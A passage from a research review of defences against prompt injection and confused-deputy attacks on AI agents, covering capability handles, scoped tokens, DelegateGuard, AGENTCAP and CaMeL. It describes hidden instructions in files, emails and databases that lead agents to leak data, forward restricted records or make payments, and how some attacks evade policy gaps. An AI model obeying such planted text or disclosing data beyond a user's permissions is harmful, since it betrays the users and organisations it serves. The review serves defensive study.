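Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since agents are supposed to follow the instruction files in their folders. That seems too strong, because a vendor could refuse to trust a folder that websites can write to, or keep an agent's settings where the agent cannot change them. Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, as KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) points out, so it benefits if customers believe that only monitoring will help. Its finding that about half its customers run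 coding agents in Downloads may not hold for other companies.

### When one agent acts on another's request

In all the experiments described so far except Goel's shell scenario, someone had planted hostile text or a harmful script. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested what happens when an employee simply asks for information they are not allowed to see. In their simulated company, one agent passed an employee's question to a specialist agent with wider access to records, then relayed the answer. A list specified which information the employee was entitled to receive.

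The researchers ran the simulation 90 times, using ten models and three kinds of records. Restricted information reached the employee in 70 runs, or 78 percent. The specialist could have asked what the employee was allowed to see, but never did. The relaying agent passed on 70 of the specialist's 73 disclosures.

The models did withhold some information. In 30 runs involving personnel records, no employee received salary data, but 21 received performance ratings and 21 learned who was on a watch list or an improvement plan. The models may have treated salaries as more sensitive than the other fields. If so, they relied on general ideas about privacy rather than on this employee's permissions, which nobody had looked up.

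Ma and colleagues then changed the system to send the employee's verified permissions along with the question. In 20 new runs, the agents disclosed no restricted information and still answered every question. These runs used one fixed model, so the results are not directly comparable with the 78 percent average across ten models.

*Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) added an attacker to a similar arrangement and tested GPT-4o mini in four frameworks: LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw. A project summary contained a request to read a protected file, and one agent passed the request to another that had permission to read the file. The privileged agent revealed the file's contents in all four frameworks when there was no check, and in none when software first checked whether the request came from an agent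 entitled to make it.

A companion experiment gave the same result for a message falsely claiming that a reviewer had approved an action. All four frameworks carried out the action when they relied on the message, and none did when they required a separate approval record. The paper reports one outcome for each framework rather than a success rate, so it does not show how reliably the attack or the check works. In the protected version of the file experiment, the software also deleted the unauthorized request and withheld the file-reading tool, so the model had no chance to misuse it.

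The same study includes an example of an attempt that did not become a breach. In a test with hostile shell commands, the model in LangChain adopted the commands, but an approval step interrupted them before they ran. In the other three frameworks, the model did not adopt the commands. If the study had counted only damage, all four frameworks would have looked equally cautious.

### Do better models reduce the need for checks?

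The studies changed different parts of the system, so their percentages do not belong on one scale.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Models | Trials | Baseline | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellafe Zuvic, model comparison | The model | 27 | Several per model | 0.603 mean attempt rate (cheaper) | 0.189 (flagship) |
| Mellafe Zuvic, payout call | The software | None, a fixed call | One call, run both ways | Call ran | Call refused |
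| Lan and colleagues, domain list | The software | Qwen2.5 7B | 30 per condition | 30 of 30 leaked | 0 of 30 |
| *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* | Tools, inputs and environment | GPT-5.1 | 10 per condition | 4 to 10 of 10 unsafe | 0 to 5 of 10 |
| Forever Security | The product and the planted file | Codex and Claude Code | Repeated attempts | Over 90% (Codex); about 50% (Claude Code) | No added check |
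| Ma and colleagues | The model, then the delegation | 10, then 1 | 90, then 20 | 70 of 90 disclosed | 0 of 20 |
| Lazer and colleagues, agent requests | The framework and the check | GPT-4o mini | One outcome per framework | 4 of 4 compromised | 0 of 4 |

The gap between 0.603 and 0.189 is the best evidence that better models help. It counts against Lan and colleagues, who expect stronger models to be more vulnerable because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably. That may still be true of some models, since GPT-5.1 followed hidden instructions in nine of Goel's ten unprotected runs. None of the studies that name their models tested the strongest ones available at the end of 2026, so current attempt rates could be lower.

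A low attempt rate may not last once an attacker adapts. GPT-4o mini made an attempt in every trial of the 27-model comparison, yet it ignored three of the four wordings that Lazer and colleagues used to request a protected file. The fourth wording succeeded in three frameworks but not in AutoGen, so a single model's rate depends on the wording and the framework. Attackers can choose the wording that works and try repeatedly. If a model followed 1 percent of hostile instructions and each try were independent, an attacker would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 100 tries.

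In the experiment with no attacker, newer models were not consistently safer. Ma and colleagues found disclosures in six of nine runs with GPT-5.6 Terra and three of nine with GPT-5.5, but in only one of nine with Llama 3.3 70B, the oldest model they tested. Nine runs are too few to rank models, and a model can also avoid disclosing restricted data by failing to find it. A better model might check an employee's permissions, but it would still need a record of them, which software can consult every time.

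Better models matter most when a harmful call satisfies the policy. ScopeGate would allow a refund below the ceiling to an approved customer who was not owed one, and a list of permitted domains would let an agent send a secret to any site on it. Whether such a call goes ahead depends on the model's judgment or on a human reviewer.

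## Tests of designs that pass permission with each request

ScopeGate left a payment tool with all its permissions and checked each call before the tool ran. Under Hardy's preferred repair, the helper instead starts with almost no permissions, and each request brings the ones it needs. Unix-like operating systems can already do this with files.

### Passing an open file

To open a file, a program gives the operating system the file's name. The system checks whether the program may use that file and, if so, returns a handle, a small number that stands for the open file. The program then reads or writes through the handle and no longer needs the name.

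A requester can also open a document under its own permissions and send the open handle to a helper on the same machine over a local socket. According to Linux man-pages' *unix* (2026), the helper receives a duplicate handle that refers to the same open file. The helper reads the document through this duplicate, so it doesn't need to look up a name. If the requester lacks permission to open the document, it has no handle to send.

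Such a handle is a capability in Hardy's sense. A program cannot forge one by typing the number 7 into a message, since each program has its own numbering. (The Model Context Protocol's handles for unfinished work are ordinary text, which is easy to copy.)

Passing handles achieves little if the helper can still open other files by name. Watson, Anderson and colleagues addressed this in *Capsicum* (2010) by adding a restricted mode to the operating system FreeBSD. A process in this mode cannot open files by name, and neither it nor any process it starts can leave the mode. An ordinary read-only handle still lets its holder change the file's permission settings, so Capsicum also lets the sender choose which of about 60 rights a handle carries. A handle made from a restricted one cannot have any rights that the original lacks.

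Watson and colleagues tested this design on gzip, a compression program. They split it into a part that opens files with the user's permissions and a confined part that does the compressing. Each request to the confined part carries one handle for the input and one for the output. The change added 409 lines, about 16 percent of the program's source, and 2.37 milliseconds to each run. For files of about half a megabyte, the old and new versions took nearly the same time. The first attempt ran faster than expected because the programmers had forgotten to send the compression level to the confined part, which then used the wrong method. Watson and colleagues call this kind of programming difficulty the largest problem with their approach.

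### File choosers and tokens

When a user picks a document in an Open dialog, most programs receive the document's name and open it with the user's permissions, which would also let them open any of the user's other files. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) describes an alternative in which the operating system runs the dialog, opens the chosen file and gives the program only the handle. The user picks a file as before, but that choice now also grants the program access to it. The program needs no access to the rest of the disk, and the user doesn't have to answer a separate permission prompt, which people soon learn to answer without reading.

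Linux desktops have a dialog of this kind. Flatpak's *File Chooser* describes how a confined application can use it to ask for files it can't otherwise access. If an agent runtime used the same dialog, the user would pick the file, and neither the model nor a web page it had read could substitute another. This suits tasks that involve a few files, but someone who wants an agent to convert 300 documents overnight will probably pick a whole folder, and the grant will cover everything in it.

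A file handle works only on the machine whose operating system issued it, but a token can carry permission for a service elsewhere. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from the software security company Semgrep, proposes that agents request a token for each task. In its example, an agent summarizing quarterly reports asks to read and list one folder until 13:00. Before handing part of the work to another agent, it narrows the token to reading a single report until 12:30.

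Some token formats let the holder add restrictions without contacting the service. In one of them, the macaroon, the service computes a signature from a secret key K, and each new restriction turns the last signature into a new one:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)
sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, restriction i)

Nobody can practically reverse HMAC, so someone who receives s₂ can add a third restriction but cannot recover s₁ to remove the second. The service, which knows K, can repeat the whole calculation and check that the request obeys every restriction.

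Semgrep proposes introducing such tokens gradually, with services at first still accepting requests without them. Older software would keep working, but until services refused such requests, a misled agent could regain its old permissions by leaving out the token.

### One document, two converters

Suppose a user asks an agent for a PDF of a contract, and the agent runtime creates an empty file for the result. One converter takes the names of an input file and an output file, and runs under an account that can read and write 10,000 files, including the contract and the empty file. A second converter receives a handle for reading the contract and a handle for writing the PDF, and cannot open files by name. Its output is limited to 50 megabytes and the job to 60 seconds.

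```
by name:     convert("contract.docx", "contract.pdf")

by handle:   input  := open contract.docx for reading
             output := open contract.pdf for writing
             start a converter that cannot open names
             send it input and output
             stop it after 60 seconds or 50 megabytes
```

| | Converter that opens names | Converter that receives handles |
|---|---|---|
| Files it can read during the job | 10,000 | 1 |
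| Files it can write during the job | 10,000 | 1 |
| Pairs of input and output it could use | 99,990,000 | 1 |
| Honest request | Makes the PDF | Makes the PDF |
| Mistaken request for a file the user may not read | Converts it | Never receives it |
| Mistaken request for a file the user may read | Converts it | Converts it |
| Request cancelled after 10 seconds | May still finish, or even start later | Ends when the runtime stops it, or 50 seconds later at most |

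Any of the 10,000 files can be the input and any of the other 9,999 can be the output, which gives the number of pairs. The smaller numbers assume a fresh process for each job. A single process that handled 100 jobs at once would hold 200 handles, and a flaw in its document reader could expose all of them.

These counts describe only the converter. The runtime can still open any file its own account can, so if that includes the same 10,000 files, a misled model can still pick the wrong one. If the runtime's account is limited to a project folder with 40 files, requests to the converter can reach only those 40. The design limits the helper to the requester's access, so it helps only to the extent that the requester has less access than the helper.

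Even a legitimate request can produce an incomplete document when the converter relies on handles. If the contract links to a company logo stored in another file, the converter that opens files by name will fetch the logo, but the one that uses handles will leave it out unless the runtime sends a third handle. The converter that uses handles could not have had Mammoth's flaw, because a link to a private file would fail for the same reason.

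Suppose the model picks a file of salaries instead of the contract. If the user isn't allowed to read that file, the converter that opens files by name becomes a confused deputy, because its own account can read it. With handles, the runtime tries to open the file under the user's permissions and fails before the converter starts. (A runtime with wider permissions than the user would have to check the user's rights itself.) If the user is allowed to read the file, both converters produce the wrong PDF, because a handle doesn't indicate which document the user meant.

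To cancel a job, the runtime has to stop the converter process. Closing the runtime's own handles leaves the converter's duplicates open, and neither ordinary handles nor Capsicum's expire. Capsicum makes stopping the process simpler by giving the runtime a handle that ends the process when closed. The 60-second limit covers the case where the cancellation gets lost. A converter that opens files by name needs no handle, so a job waiting in its queue can start long after the user has cancelled it, unless someone has programmed the queue to check for cancellations.

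### DelegateGuard

*DelegateGuard* applies the same idea to agents that pass work to other agents. A trusted program turns the user's request into a first grant. A monitor, which is ordinary software outside the model, keeps all the grants in a table and checks every action that moves data.

A grant specifies who holds it, the purpose, the kinds of data the holder may handle, the permitted operations, the permitted destinations and how many times the work may pass on to someone else. In the paper's own example, a worker formats a summary of a confidential contract. With the PDF converter in the worker's place, the grants might look like this:

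| Part of the grant | Assistant | Converter |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | contract.pdf | contract.pdf/convert |
| Data labels | Confidential contract | Confidential contract |
| Operations | Read, transform, transmit, delegate | Transform, transmit |
| Destinations | Reply to the user, internal storage | Reply to the user |
| Further delegations | 1 | 0 |

When the assistant delegates, the monitor compares the proposed grant with the assistant's own. The new grant's purpose must fall within the old one's, each of its sets must be a subset of the corresponding old set, and it must allow fewer further delegations. The assistant therefore cannot add an outside web address to the converter's destinations, even if it follows hidden instructions in the contract. When someone revokes a grant, the monitor also revokes every grant derived from it, so a converter that resumes after the cancellation can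 do nothing. The prototype doesn't include expiry times, so a 60-second limit would have to be added.

A worker using a grant still has to name a destination, which it would not have to do with a file handle. The monitor checks that the destination is on the grant's list, but if the list has two destinations, a misled worker can still choose the wrong one.

#### The tests

The researchers built five office workflows: sorting email, scheduling, summarizing contracts, reviewing code and following up with customers. They placed hostile text in a tool's output, in shared memory or in another agent's message. The text contained instructions for the worker to send data outside, give another agent wider permissions or act after a cancellation. Combining the workflows, locations and instructions produced 45 attacks, each paired with a legitimate action.

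In a test with prepared actions and no model, the monitor blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 legitimate actions. This tested the programming, because every attack involved an action the rules exclude. A run over 517,401 messages from Enron's email archive also tested the programming. The monitor reads labels and not messages, so the run showed that it could handle the volume.

Two small open models then acted as the worker. Qwen2.5 7B proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 of the 45 cases and Llama 3.2 3B in 44, and the monitor blocked all of these proposals. It did not stop every leak in longer conversations, where Qwen leaked data in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in 9 with it. All 45 legitimate runs still finished with the monitor in place. In one of the blocked runs, the model had a chance to change its plan after the refusal but made the same request again.

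All nine leaks came from the code-review workflow, where the worker's proper task was to post a comment that outsiders could read. Each workflow had nine attacks, so the monitor stopped none of the leaks in code review. The overall leak rate of 20 percent is therefore the share of tested workflows that had a public destination. When the researchers tested three more workflows with public destinations, 36 of 84 attacks caused leaks.

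They prove that this is unavoidable for any monitor that ignores a message's content and length. If such a monitor allows a harmless comment, it must also allow one containing a secret if the two are otherwise identical.

#### The alternatives

For a harder test, the researchers wrote 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the worker's permissions, and compared DelegateGuard with simpler defences:

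| Defence | Attacks that leaked, of 26 | Legitimate actions blocked, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 |
| A fixed list of destinations | 3 | 0 |
| Rules on where each kind of data may go | 3 | 0 |
| A filter that blocks any message containing the secret | 0 | 4 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 |

DelegateGuard was no better than a fixed list at preventing leaks. This was also true in 450 complete runs, where both had a leak rate of 20 percent, compared with 73 percent with no defence. The filter stopped every leak but let only 20 percent of the legitimate tasks finish.

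Grants did better in ten other cases, all of which DelegateGuard refused and the fixed list allowed. In five, a worker tried to finish a job after the user had cancelled it, and in the other five it tried to send the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination. The fixed list is much simpler, though, so an operator whose agents rarely delegate and whose tasks rarely change might reasonably choose it.

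The data labels are a weak point. The design relies on trusted software to attach them, but in some of the 26 attacks the worker described its own data and left the label off. The monitor's label check passes such data because an empty set of labels is a subset of every grant. The other checks still apply, so these attacks leaked data only where the destination was public.

Each check takes one or two microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to reply. The larger burden is probably the work of labelling data and writing the rules for the first grant, which the study did not measure.

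### AGENTCAP

The DelegateGuard researchers wrote their own test cases, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, used two public collections of attacks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. They tested a system that issues a new token for each tool call. The agent proposes a call and states its purpose. A policy engine decides whether to allow it and, if so, signs a token for that action and resource. A separate gateway verifies the token just before the tool runs.

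In the paper's banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. The policy engine also checks where the recipient's name came from. If the name appears only in material the agent has read, such as an old transaction record, the engine rejects the request. The user's instructions count as a trusted source, so the agent can pay someone the user has named.

A token's holder may shorten its life or reduce its number of uses before passing it on, but may not change the action or resource. This is less flexible than DelegateGuard. An assistant with a token for a folder could not narrow the token to one contract in it before passing it to a converter, and would have to ask the policy engine for a new one.

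| Attack collection | Model | Attacks that succeeded without AGENTCAP | With AGENTCAP | Fall in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 2.0 points |

The collections contain 949 and 1,054 attacks, so the reductions are too large to be due to chance, although each figure comes from a single run. The differences in completed tasks are smaller and less certain. Issuing a token and verifying it each took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

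The policies had gaps despite the zeros for GPT-5.4. GPT-4o ran under the same policies, and some attacks got through because the policy left an argument unprotected or a source unlabelled. GPT-5.4 happened not to propose calls that used those gaps. Other attacks on GPT-4o aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tools cannot prevent. An attacker who knew the policy could look for gaps, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave such attackers to future work.

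They wrote the policies before the tests and did not adjust them afterwards, but they had the descriptions of the users' tasks while writing. A company writing a policy for its staff will not have a complete list of what they will ask for. Progent, an older system they ran for comparison, has a model write the policy for each task. It stopped about as many attacks on GPT-4o as AGENTCAP did, but completed 68 percent of ordinary tasks, against AGENTCAP's 78 percent, often because the generated policy did not allow a legitimate argument.

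AGENTCAP also keeps a trust score for each agent, which could penalize honest mistakes heavily. The score starts at 0.8. A refused request multiplies it by 0.7, while a normal result raises it by 1 percent of the difference between the score and 1. The banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so under these settings a single refusal would stop an agent from making payments until it had completed 79 normal actions. After three refusals in a row, it would lose all its permissions.

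### Objection: the grants will be too broad

Every design of this kind enforces the grant it receives, and people who write grants tend to allow more than necessary for convenience. DelegateGuard tested the effect by adding one outside web address to the first grant and leaving the monitor unchanged. Of the 45 attacks, 30 succeeded, and only the 15 that depended on a cancelled grant still failed. Some other errors were harmless, such as including an unused operation, while leaving out a necessary one blocked every legitimate action. Operators will notice a missing operation at once, but an extra destination causes no trouble until someone abuses it.

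Software can find some excessive grants in advance. AGENTCAP includes a program that lists which permissions an agent could hold at the same time, and warns if one of them reads sensitive data while another sends messages outside. In a customer service policy, the program also found that no agent could use the permission to delete a customer, because two rules conflicted. But the program cannot tell whether a particular task needs a permission that the policy allows.

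Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, argue that nobody can set an agent's permissions in advance, because what it needs depends on the task. In their system, IntentCap, a model drafts a single-use grant of permissions, and ordinary software checks each part against the source allowed to supply it. In their example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the results in a named code repository. The report's text may come from the PDFs, but the repository's name must come from the user. If hidden text in a PDF names another repository, the software finds no match for that name in the user's request and rejects the grant.

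When Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 recorded events from public test collections, IntentCap accepted nothing unsafe. When they treated all four kinds of source as equally trusted, it accepted 94 percent of the events it should have refused. This is good evidence that separating the sources is what prevents unsafe acceptances. But replayed events cannot react to a refusal as a live agent can, and Zheng and colleagues have not yet measured how often attacks succeed from start to finish. The method also needs users to name their files and destinations explicitly, and many people will write requests like "send this to the usual place" instead.

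### Objection: permission is hard to take back

Revoking a handle or token is harder than removing a name from an access list, because the handle or token may already have gone to several programs. The usual solution is to put an intermediary between the holder and the resource. For example, the contract's owner could give the converter a connection to a small program that reads the file and forwards its contents. The owner could switch that program off at any time, and the program could also enforce a size or time limit. Compared with a direct handle, this adds overhead that grows with the file's size, because every byte passes through another process.

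Programming languages can also limit how long a permission lasts. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have agents write short Scala programs in which permission to use a folder is a value that exists only inside one block of code. The compiler rejects any program that would save the value for later. The user doesn't have to remember to revoke the permission, but this works only for code that goes through the compiler.

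An agent's saved state may include permissions that have since been revoked. Whenever an agent restarts from a saved copy, *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) compares the saved permissions with the current ones and keeps only those that appear in both.

Critics also worry that a holder will pass a permission to someone the owner would not approve of. Habitat Chronicles replies that access lists have the same problem, because people share passwords, and a password gives access to far more than one file. It recommends making it easy to delegate through an intermediary that records who received what. DelegateGuard and AGENTCAP are stricter and tie each grant to a particular agent, so no other agent can use a copied token. AGENTCAP refused all nine test attempts to widen a delegated token or use it in an unrelated session. Neither system can stop a legitimate holder from reading a document and telling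 someone else what it contains.

None of these methods can undo a use that has already happened. If the converter has read the contract before the user cancels, revocation only prevents it from reading more.

### Objection: existing tools expect names

Most tools that agents use today take a file name as text. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) notes that a user's approval of a tool on their own machine doesn't limit which files the tool's server can open. Replacing file names with handles requires changing the tools and sometimes the libraries they depend on.

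Capsicum Linux's *Capsicumizing strings* (2015) follows one such conversion in detail. The program, strings, looks for readable text in other files, and a malicious file could take control of it. David Drysdale rewrote it to open all its input files first and then give up the ability to open more. Strings relied on a library that normally opened files by name but could also accept an open file. The library closed that file when it finished, sometimes too early, so Drysdale gave it a duplicate. In the first tests, some files produced no output because the library needed a right he had not granted. The job took four small changes, plus a fifth to close an input he had overlooked. A large document converter, with dozens of libraries and optional plugins, would take much longer.

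A compatibility layer can make such changes unnecessary. Snapcraft's *XDG Desktop Portals* describes how the Linux file chooser makes the selected file appear under a special path, so an application can open it by name as usual. That path gives access only to the file the user chose. However, files lose their executable permission, and older versions do not support choosing a folder.

New tools can avoid names from the beginning. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), an agent's program must use a special path value to read a file, and the compiler rejects ordinary text in its place. Odersky and colleagues found little sign that agents have more trouble working this way than with ordinary tool calls. With their Scala system, three models' completion rates on customer-service tasks were 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary tool calls. On software repairs, the rate for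 the one model they tested fell from 43.3 to 41.7 percent. The compiler's guarantees don't cover outside programs. If the agent's code starts an ordinary PDF converter, that converter can open any file its account allows, so Odersky and colleagues recommend confining it as well.

### Objection: a valid handle can still do harm

A converter with one handle for reading and one for writing can still produce a false PDF, for example by changing a price in the contract or filling the output with 50 megabytes of nonsense. Drysdale notes that even his confined version of `strings` would let an attacker print arbitrary data or exhaust the machine's resources. The counterargument is that the damage stays within one document and one job, which is a real gain if the alternative is 10,000 files. But someone who signs the contract without rereading it could still agree to an altered price.

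Handles remove the confusion that Hardy described if the helper has no other permissions. The converter cannot open a file for someone with no right to it, because it has no authority of its own to open files. It also doesn't need to identify the requester, because the operating system has already checked that whoever opened the file was allowed to.

These designs don't stop the agent itself from being confused, as with the personnel manager and the applicant's letter. If hidden text in the contract tells the agent to convert a salary file that the user is allowed to read, the runtime opens the file and sends a valid handle. The handle doesn't record whether the instruction came from the user or the contract.

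AGENTCAP and IntentCap add such a record by checking where each important value came from, which is closer to the provenance tracking of Rajani and colleagues than to Hardy's capabilities. The check can be crude. For example, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao describe a rule that accepts a value if it also appears in the user's instructions. If a user wrote "convert the contract, but leave salaries.docx alone", that rule would accept salaries.docx.

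## Tests of designs that check requests or confine the helper

An operator who can't rewrite every tool to accept handles can leave a helper's permissions unchanged and control how the helper uses them. Software can check who is asking and for what task, or where the details of a request came from. The operator can also confine the agent so that it can reach fewer helpers.

### Tokens that name the user and the agent

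OAuth Token Exchange, a published standard, lets an agent runtime exchange a user's token for one intended for another service. The new token can identify both the user and the agent acting for them, so the service can look up the permissions of each.

The service also needs to know the task. If U is what the user may do, A what the agent may do and T what the task needs, then

allowed = U ∩ A ∩ T

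A request can fail on any one of the sets alone. The employee's request for a colleague's salary fails on U, even if the agent may read every record. A finance director's request to approve an invoice fails on A if the company never lets software approve invoices, even though the director may approve invoices of any size. In the invoice example, both the user and the finance agent may make payments, but the user asked only for a summary, so the payment fails only on T. A token that named only the user and the agent would let it through.

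Companies usually have records of U and A, but T is harder to obtain. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that an ordinary OAuth permission to send email doesn't specify the recipient or the purpose. A newer standard, Rich Authorization Requests, can describe a single transaction in detail, but someone still has to turn the user's words into that description. In the paper's example, a user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo, with a spending limit of $1,500. The agent finds one for $847, but a misled agent could book a $1,400 flight to Tokyo without exceeding the limit.

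Current products often lose track of the user as well as the task. According to the same paper's review of the documentation for Amazon's Bedrock Agents, each call can be traced to the agent's service account but not to a person. When one agent calls another, it uses the permissions granted to that account, which are not narrowed to what the user delegated. The paper also cites a 2026 industry survey in which only 28 percent of organisations said they could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems.

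Hartman, in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, proposes a broker that issues a credential for each action. One part of the broker approves or rejects requests but holds no credentials, and another issues credentials but can't approve requests. An agent that needs to read a cloud service's performance data might receive a read-only token that expires after 60 seconds. Hartman argues that an attacker who misled the agent then could not move on to the database or the messaging system, because the tokens for those would not exist yet. But the agent could ask the broker for them. The broker judges each request partly from the agent's description of what it needs, so a misled agent might describe a harmful action as part of its job. Hartman is promoting a draft standard and reports no tests of it.

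### The invoice payment at each handover

The invoice example has five handovers. The check in the last column would preserve the read-only limit or detect that it had gone.

| Handover | What passes | The read-only limit | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to main agent | "Summarize the invoices" | Present, but only in the wording | Record a grant to read invoices and nothing else |
| Inbox to main agent | An email asking for a payment | Still present | Label the text as untrusted |
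| Main agent to finance agent | A request to pay | Lost | Refuse to delegate anything outside the main agent's grant |
| Finance agent to payment tool | Payee, amount and a valid credential | Absent | Compare the call with U, A and T |
| Payment tool to payment service | A valid credential | Absent | Require the user and the task to accompany the credential |

The limit disappears at the third handover because the main agent describes a payment without mentioning that the user wanted a summary. The finance agent has its own permission to pay, so every later check on its credential succeeds. Under the paper's rule for handovers, no agent may grant more permission than it received, so the finance agent would receive permission only to read invoices, and the payment would fail.

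The rule works only if the finance agent can't fall back on its own permission when it handles someone else's request. A second check at the payment tool would catch that mistake if the tool received the record of the task. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, disclosures stopped once the user's verified permissions were sent with the question, which suggests that forwarding such information is practical. *Authorization Architectures* did not test the invoice case experimentally.

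The location of the check also matters. The paper describes a similar case in which a calendar invitation contains instructions for an agent to email the user's salary details to an outsider. A check in the agent runtime can detect that the request came from the invitation, but it doesn't cover calls that another agent makes by a different route. A check at the email service covers every call, but the only information it has may be that the token is valid and the recipient is external. In that case, it would have to refuse all external email or let this message through. The paper therefore recommends checks in several places, with earlier checks passing the user's identity and the task to later ones.

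### How CaMeL tracks provenance

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, prevents untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions in the first place. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its three main parts:

- A **privileged model** reads the user's request but no untrusted material. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and in what order.
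- A **quarantined model** reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material. It has no tools and can only return values, such as a name or a summary.
- An **interpreter**, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels every value with its sources and with who may read it, and checks the labels against a policy before each tool call.

For a request to tell Bob about a meeting, the program might look like this:

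```
messages := read the team channel
address  := ask the quarantined model for Bob's address in messages
send "Meeting at 3pm" to address
```

A hostile message in the channel can't add a fourth line to the program, because the privileged model finished writing it before anyone opened the channel. In the invoice example, a program for summarizing invoices would contain no payment step, so the email could not cause a payment.

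The hostile message could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. That address would be labeled as coming from the channel, so a policy that accepts only recipients named by the user would block the outgoing message. But the policy would also block a message to Bob's real address if that address came from the channel. Much of CaMeL's loss of usefulness comes from cases like this, where a legitimate task needs a value from an untrusted source.

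CaMeL's labels resemble the tracking that Rajani and colleagues proved effective, and they can miss the same kind of influence through branches. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that CaMeL labels a value changed on the branch a program takes, but not a value left unchanged because the program skipped a branch. A program can therefore reveal a secret by leaving a value unchanged. They also found that CaMeL doesn't track its retry mechanism, so repeated attempts could reveal a secret one bit at a time. Their own language closes such gaps, with computer-checked proofs.

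### CaMeL's cost in completed tasks

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in its original tests on AgentDojo, the public collection of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, with comparable task performance. Later tests by other researchers confirm the security but show a much larger loss of task performance. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 and had a low rate of successful attacks. It lets the model read each result before choosing its next step, as is usual. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's published code to their test, which may have put CaMeL at some disadvantage.

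Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on the same 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, and it completed 49. Their own system, CaMeLoT, checks a program against the policies before running any of it, so it avoids starting work that a policy would later interrupt. It completed 51 tasks, only two more than CaMeL. Both systems blocked 17 tasks even though the test contained no attacks.

Two separate problems explain these figures. The privileged model has to plan without access to any results, which is difficult when a tool's output isn't known in advance, and the policies then reject some plans that would have worked. Garby and colleagues separated the two effects on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With the policies on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs, about half as many as with them off.

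They also divided the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking collection into two groups. In 97, the attack needed an action that the user's task would never include, so planning in advance was generally enough to stop it. Labels mattered only in the other 47. With one model, CaMeL resisted 138 of 141 attacks in this harder group even without its policies. On this benchmark, the policies therefore halved the number of completed tasks and stopped only a few more attacks. They would probably look more worthwhile against messages written specifically to change values in an approved plan.

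Garby and colleagues' agent, RANDORI, completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with its policies on, and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. It completed more tasks partly because of endorsement, which lets the privileged model's program declare that it will accept a particular untrusted value. Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it. The attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, RANDORI blocked that attack but could not complete tasks that legitimately depended on a file.

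Labels cannot distinguish a real bill from a false one in that case, because both come from the same source. The payment service would need other information, such as a list of approved payees like ScopeGate's.

Provenance tracking also uses more computing. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied it to agents that operate a computer through its screen. A design based on CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. One based on Fides, another labelling system, used 29.6 times as many because it sent the whole history back to the planner at every step. Neither design protected the agent completely. A fake cookie notice on a web page could still mislead the agent about where to click, without changing its plan.

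### When one CaMeL agent instructs another

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that CaMeL's protection can fail at the same kind of handover as in the invoice example. In the test, a main agent obtained job applicants' details from a database agent and asked a notification agent to send a colleague a summary. All three agents used CaMeL. Someone had planted an instruction in the database, and the main agent correctly treated it as data. But the main agent then included the instruction in its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's instructions and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

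The proposed repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each message that one agent sends another into instructions and data. The receiving agent's privileged model gets only the instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The data keeps its labels when it passes between agents.

Peters-Gill and colleagues converted AgentDojo into a multi-agent test and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9 percent succeeded with no defence, 0.2 percent when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents crossed a boundary between them. This difference is small, but the researchers also proved that protecting each agent separately can't guarantee the safety of the whole system if any tool returns untrusted data and users can freely combine the agents' tools.

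On a second set of 112 industrial tasks, the completion rate of separate CaMeL agents was 21.6 percentage points lower than that of undefended agents, and multi-CaMeL's was another 3.2 points lower. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Stronger models seem to be better at planning without seeing the data. CaMeL's policies were turned off in these tests, so the drops do not include tasks that the policies would have blocked.

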